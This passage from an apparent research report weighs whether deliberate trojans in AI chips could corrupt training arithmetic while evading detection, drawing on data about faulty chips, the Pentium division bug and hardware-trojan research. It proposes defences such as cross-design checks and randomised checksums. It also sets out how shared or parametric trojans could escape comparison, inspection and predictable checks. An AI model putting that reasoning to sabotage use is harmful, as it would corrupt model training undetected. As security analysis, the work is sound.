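The evidence for step 1 is strong, since Google estimates that about 1,000 of every million chips reaching its fleet corrupt data. Step 2 fits some operators better than others. Google found most of the defective machines on one large platform only through suspicious events or failed checks in live services. At ByteDance, however, most of the incidents caught by checking the arithmetic had caused no visible failure.

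Step 3 is true, but it leaves out the hard part of sabotage, which is producing an error that stays hidden and also achieves the saboteur's goal. The recorded faults were accidents, so none of them was an attempt to do this.

### What carries over

Testing every possible input is impossible, whether the fault is deliberate or accidental. A post on the mailing list of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, makes this point about operands of 64 bits or more (*new paper on cryptography compromise from bugs in arithmetic*). There are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-bit operands, so a million chips that each tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10^16 years to test them all.

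This limit matters less for AI chips, which mostly multiply 16-bit numbers. A chip can try all pairs of those in seconds, though that won't expose every fault. An error triggered only by rare operands is also less useful to a saboteur, because operands that almost never occur in tests will probably almost never occur in training either.

The absence of logs carries over completely, because most arithmetic has no checking circuit, whatever the cause of the error.

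Engineers would also suspect software first if a fault were deliberate, perhaps more so if it were in every chip. The crash rule that Mitra and colleagues describe would probably classify such a fault as a software bug, because it would affect all cores and recur in the programs that used the faulty operation. ByteDance's engineers suspected a GPU partly because the loss spiked at different steps in repeated runs. If every GPU had made the same error at the same step, they would have had good reason to search their code.

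### One faulty chip or a fault in every chip

Comparing one chip with another cannot reveal a fault that both share, as they would if someone had changed the design or the masks used to print the circuits.

Google's fuzzing tests could miss a deliberate fault shared by all processors of one type, because Google keeps only the test programs on which all its processor types agree. It would drop a program that exposed the fault unless an engineer investigated the disagreement.

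Taking chips apart has the opposite strength. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, a Stanford paper on detecting hardware trojans, calculated how many chips an inspector would have to destroy to find one. They assumed that dissecting an altered chip always reveals the trojan. If a large batch contains a altered chips and the inspector destroys a share s of the batch, then

P(finding at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − s)^a.

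| Chips in the batch | Chips with the trojan | Share to destroy for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | All | A single chip |
| 100,000 | 50 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% |

(The formula gives slightly higher shares for the two middle rows, 9 and 60 percent.)

Dissection and comparison therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. Dissection will probably miss a trojan that is in only a few chips, but those chips can be compared with the many unaltered ones. If every chip has the trojan, comparing chips of the same design won't reveal it, but dissecting one chip may be enough.

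Inspection may miss a deliberate fault. An inspector needs a correct design to compare the silicon with, and Wu and colleagues assume that the original design description is trustworthy. If someone had tampered with that description, the silicon would match it, so the comparison would not show the change. Wu and colleagues also warn that some changes to transistors are very hard to see without removing the chip's layers.

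### The Pentium division bug

The best-known arithmetic error shared by every chip of the same design was an accident. Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a fault in its division circuit.

The Pentium calculated a quotient in base 4, one digit at a time, much as in long division. It looked up each digit in a table with 2,048 cells. The digits could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a later digit could correct one that was slightly too high, just as 4 tens minus 2 makes 38. But all the later digits together can add at most

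2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

of one unit in the current position. Five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0, and the later digits could not make up the difference.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip's transistors under a microscope to work out the contents of the table, and found that 16 entries were missing. Omitting 11 of them had no effect. Intel had blamed a script that left out five entries. Shirriff thinks the program that generated the table used the wrong boundary for the region that had to contain 2, because a copying error would not have left gaps along that boundary.

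A division reached one of the five cells only after an unlikely series of intermediate results, so about one random division in nine billion went wrong. The error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. In the worst known case, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, an error of 0.006 percent. Rounding a number to bfloat16 can change it by far more.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found the Pentium FDIV bug while counting prime numbers and summing the reciprocals of some of them. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) gives the dates.

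| 1994 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Nicely adds a Pentium to the computers doing his calculations |
| 13 June | His count of primes disagrees with a published value |
| June to September | He searches about 3,000 lines of code and finds a real bug in his compiler |
| 4 October | With the revised code, a Pentium and an older Intel 486 give different sums |
| 17 October | A second Pentium, with a different maker's motherboard, makes the same error |
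| 21 October | A 486 with the same type of data bus as his Pentium gives the right answer |
| 22 October | A third Pentium, on display in a shop, makes the same error |
| 30 October | Nicely emails magazines and other people who might have access to more Pentiums |
| 20 December | Intel agrees to replace all the faulty chips |

Nicely took four months to trace the first wrong count to the chip. The compiler bug delayed him because it seemed to explain the problem. By October, the Pentium had been in use around the world for more than a year, and he writes that none of its roughly one million users had noticed the error. Intel had found it in tests that May or summer, considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design.

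Nicely needed a published count and a different processor to find the bug, because comparing Pentiums with each other could not have revealed it. After that, the agreement between three Pentiums showed that his own chip was not simply defective.

He had also built in a safeguard that failed. His program calculated each reciprocal twice, once with the Pentium's floating-point unit and once with integer arithmetic to many more decimal places. But the integer code still used a little floating-point arithmetic, so its answers were wrong too, by a smaller amount. The two sums differed by less than the rounding error he expected, so the difference did not alert him to the fault.

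The Pentium's history is a poor guide to how long an equally frequent division error would go undetected today. About 26 billion random divisions would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one wrong result. A core that checked 100 million divisions a second could check that many in less than five minutes, provided it had correct answers from another source to compare against.

Ordinary use was a much weaker test, and the bug stayed hidden largely because it had little or no effect on nearly all users. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested once every few days. Nicely and Shirriff both find Intel's analysis more realistic. Two flawed Pentiums stayed in public use at Nicely's workplace for five years, and nobody ever collected the reward offered for showing an error that had not been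 contrived.

An error in a shared design may appear in only some chips. Shirriff describes early Intel 386 processors that multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and frequency. The layout left too little electrical margin, and only some chips failed. Intel labelled those chips for 16-bit software only. An operator who found one could easily have mistaken the design error for a defect in that chip alone.

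### Why a trojan's task is harder

Random faults can change a model without changing its loss, but that doesn't show that someone could choose the change. Nearly all the models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on faulty nodes performed normally, and the other two failed completely. Neither result would help a saboteur who wanted a particular behaviour.

A less ambitious saboteur might only want to make a competitor's models slightly worse. Research on accidental faults is more relevant to that aim, because frequent injected faults have made models worse without crashing the training run. But errors in those experiments were frequent enough that a developer who checked the arithmetic would have had many chances to find the fault.

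Engineers finish a chip's design long before anyone knows which models it will train. A new number format, compiler or model size changes which numbers reach which circuit. That probably makes it very hard to design a deliberate fault in a multiplier that will have a specific effect on a model.

Attackers have used software to corrupt calculations deliberately. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes a program that spread through networks and silently altered the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations. The article describes the malware as almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. Paganini's *Fast16* (2026) reports that attackers used it in 2005 and that the security company SentinelOne uncovered it about 21 years later.

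Those 21 years are the time until public exposure, and the targets may have noticed wrong results, or stopped using the infected computers, much earlier. The case does show that somebody thought this kind of sabotage was worth building. Because the malware spread, repeating a calculation on a second infected computer might have given the same wrong answer. But Fast16's makers could aim it at particular programs, which is much harder to do with a chip sold to many customers for many purposes.

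Waiting, on the other hand, is less likely to expose a trojan than an accidental fault. ByteDance's faulty GPUs tended to make errors more often as they aged, which made them easier to find, but a trojan built from normally working circuits need not get worse.

A parametric trojan would behave much more like a defect than other kinds would. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines it as one that makes a chip less reliable, for instance through thinner wires or weaker transistors, so that the chip fails under heavy load. The fleet data apply most directly to this kind of trojan. But its maker would probably have little control over which results came out wrong, so it would be poorly suited to producing a precise effect.

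Unlike an accidental defect, a trojan also requires somebody to alter design files, design software or masks, where colleagues and auditors may find the change. Nobody can remove it from chips already sold, so every altered chip remains as evidence.

If a trojan passed reviews of the design and silicon, and caused errors no larger or more frequent than an ordinary defect's, routine testing could take months to find it or could miss it altogether. The data on accidental faults support that conclusion, but not the broader claim that a trojan would stay hidden at least as long as a defect, because a trojan has to escape those reviews as well as the tests and alarms that a defect has to escape.

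### What security researchers have said

Cryptographers connected accidental and planted errors well before Google and Meta described their faulty chips. Shamir's 2007 note *Microprocessor Bugs Can Be Security Disasters* considered a popular processor that multiplies a single pair of integers wrongly. He argued that an intelligence organisation that "discovers (or secretly plants)" such an error could break programs that use RSA, a common encryption method, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

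In *Bug Attacks*, Biham, Carmeli and Shamir developed the idea for several encryption methods. Their best-known example was the Pentium bug, and they accepted that such a bug is only a minor nuisance in most applications.

The cryptographer Paul Kocher was less impressed by the mathematics, because researchers had long known of attacks that exploit wrong computations. But he told CRN, in *Chip Bug Could Compromise RSA-based Security Systems*, that he found the scenario of a possibly intentional defect interesting.

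The cryptographic case doesn't transfer easily to training. In Shamir's scenario, the attacker can send the vulnerable computer a chosen input, so even an extremely rare error occurs on demand, and the wrong result helps reveal the key. In training, the operands come from the data and the weights, and most single errors have little lasting effect on a stable run.

Wu and colleagues link the two fields with a trojan detector adapted from fault-tolerant computing. One of them, Subhasish Mitra, was later the lead author on Google's paper about defective chips. In the ordinary fault-tolerant design, a second circuit predicts some property of the result, and a checker compares the result against that prediction. Wu and colleagues give three reasons why this design isn't enough against a trojan.

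Ordinary checks are designed mainly for single, random faults. An attacker who knows what the checker compares can choose an error that it won't detect, so the prediction has to stay secret. Designers of fault-tolerant systems also usually assume that only one part is faulty at a time, but someone who can change the arithmetic circuit may be able to change the checker too.

These reasons support the argument from defects to trojans in one respect. Researchers used accidental or randomly inserted errors to measure the detection rates of the training checks described earlier. A check that catches 91 or 98 percent of those errors could catch a much smaller share of errors chosen to evade it.

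### Telling a trojan from a defect

Engineers who find a chip giving wrong results will assume it is defective, and they will nearly always be right. About 1,000 chips per million are accidentally faulty. If one more chip per million (an invented figure) had a trojan that was as easy to notice as a defect, engineers who blamed a defect would be right 1,000 times out of 1,001.

Operators usually respond to a faulty node by taking it out of service and having the chip replaced, which also removes the evidence. Mitra and colleagues explain that most replaced chips would cost too much to diagnose fully. Vendors often can't run a customer's full workload, for technical and legal reasons, so they repeat versions of their own factory tests, which the chip may pass again. Some returned chips in which vendors found no fault may have had design bugs. Operators therefore can't always distinguish a fault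 in one chip from a fault in every chip of the same design.

A few comparisons would narrow down the cause. The table assumes an error that an engineer can reproduce. The expected results follow from each fault's location, not from a published test.

| Comparison | Software bug | Defect in one chip | Mistake or trojan in the design | Trojan added to every chip at the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
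| Same operands on other chips of the same type | Wrong | Usually right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Same operands on a different design | Often wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Replace the chip with one of the same type | Error remains | Error disappears | Error remains | Error remains |
| Compare the silicon with the design files | They match | May show damage or a weak part | They match | They differ |

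A trojan in only a few chips would look like a defect in the first three comparisons, and only an examination of the silicon might reveal it. Even then, a parametric trojan, such as a deliberately thinned wire, might be impossible to distinguish from poor manufacturing.

The same error on several chips is strong evidence of a shared cause. If one Pentium in a thousand had been defective at random, the chance that two more were both defective would have been one in a million, and two defective chips would rarely have failed on the same division. This calculation assumes that defects are independent, but chips from one production batch can share a manufacturing weakness, so an engineer should compare chips from different batches.

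Repeatable wrong answers can also be used to find their cause. In 1994, Andreas Kaiser found 23 numbers whose reciprocals the Pentium got wrong. The engineer Tim Coe worked out from the pattern in these numbers that the chip produced two bits of the quotient at a time, and he inferred from the rarity of the errors what kind of adder it used. According to Shirriff, Coe then built a simulation that made the same errors and identified the faulty cells in the lookup table, all without opening a chip. An intermittent fault would not have produced such a clear pattern.

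None of this establishes intent. Shirriff could read the Pentium's table directly, yet his explanation of the error differs from Intel's. The architect of a later Intel processor offers a third, attributing the error to a late attempt to make the table smaller. Shirriff rejects this because the chip had unused rows that Intel could have removed. People still disagree about how this innocent mistake got into the table, so examining a chip alone is unlikely to show whether a similar error was deliberate. Investigators would also need the history of the design files, including who changed them and when.

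### Answers from different hardware

After the Pentium affair, Nicely advised running important calculations twice, preferably with different processors, operating systems and application software. He later encountered machine errors on more than fifty other occasions, mostly from memory and disks. In several of these cases, he suspected an error only because a second machine gave a different result.

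An operator of AI chips could apply the same advice to tests with known answers by calculating the answers on a different chip design. The usual floating-point standard allows only one correctly rounded result for a single basic operation such as division, so designs that follow it should agree exactly. Long sums still need a tolerance for rounding. Before retiring a faulty chip, the operator could also save the operands from every confirmed error and run them on other chips of the same type and on another design. This would take little time and would reveal a repeatable fault shared by chips of that type, which the usual replacement leaves in place.

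The answers have to be independent. Nicely's second method shared some floating-point arithmetic with the first, and that was enough to invalidate the check.

Operators can also make a checksum harder to anticipate. In the earlier matrix example, the second column of the correct product contains 22 and 50. If errors change these to 23 and 49, the column still adds up to 72, and an ordinary checksum passes. Suppose the operator multiplies the first row by 3 and the second by 5 before adding. The correct total is 3 × 22 + 5 × 50 = 316, but the wrong column gives 314. If the operator chooses new weights at random for each check, nobody can design a fault in advance that cancels out under all of them.

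Wu and colleagues used a similar idea to protect a circuit for the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The user loads the weights when the chip starts, so they are not in the design sent to the factory. In simulations, the check caught 99 percent of trojans that changed the circuit's logic, and the protection added 7.4 percent to the chip's area. The paper's other methods added 114 to 165 percent to the area of a general-purpose processor. The Fourier check needs a tolerance for rounding, so it can miss errors smaller than that tolerance.
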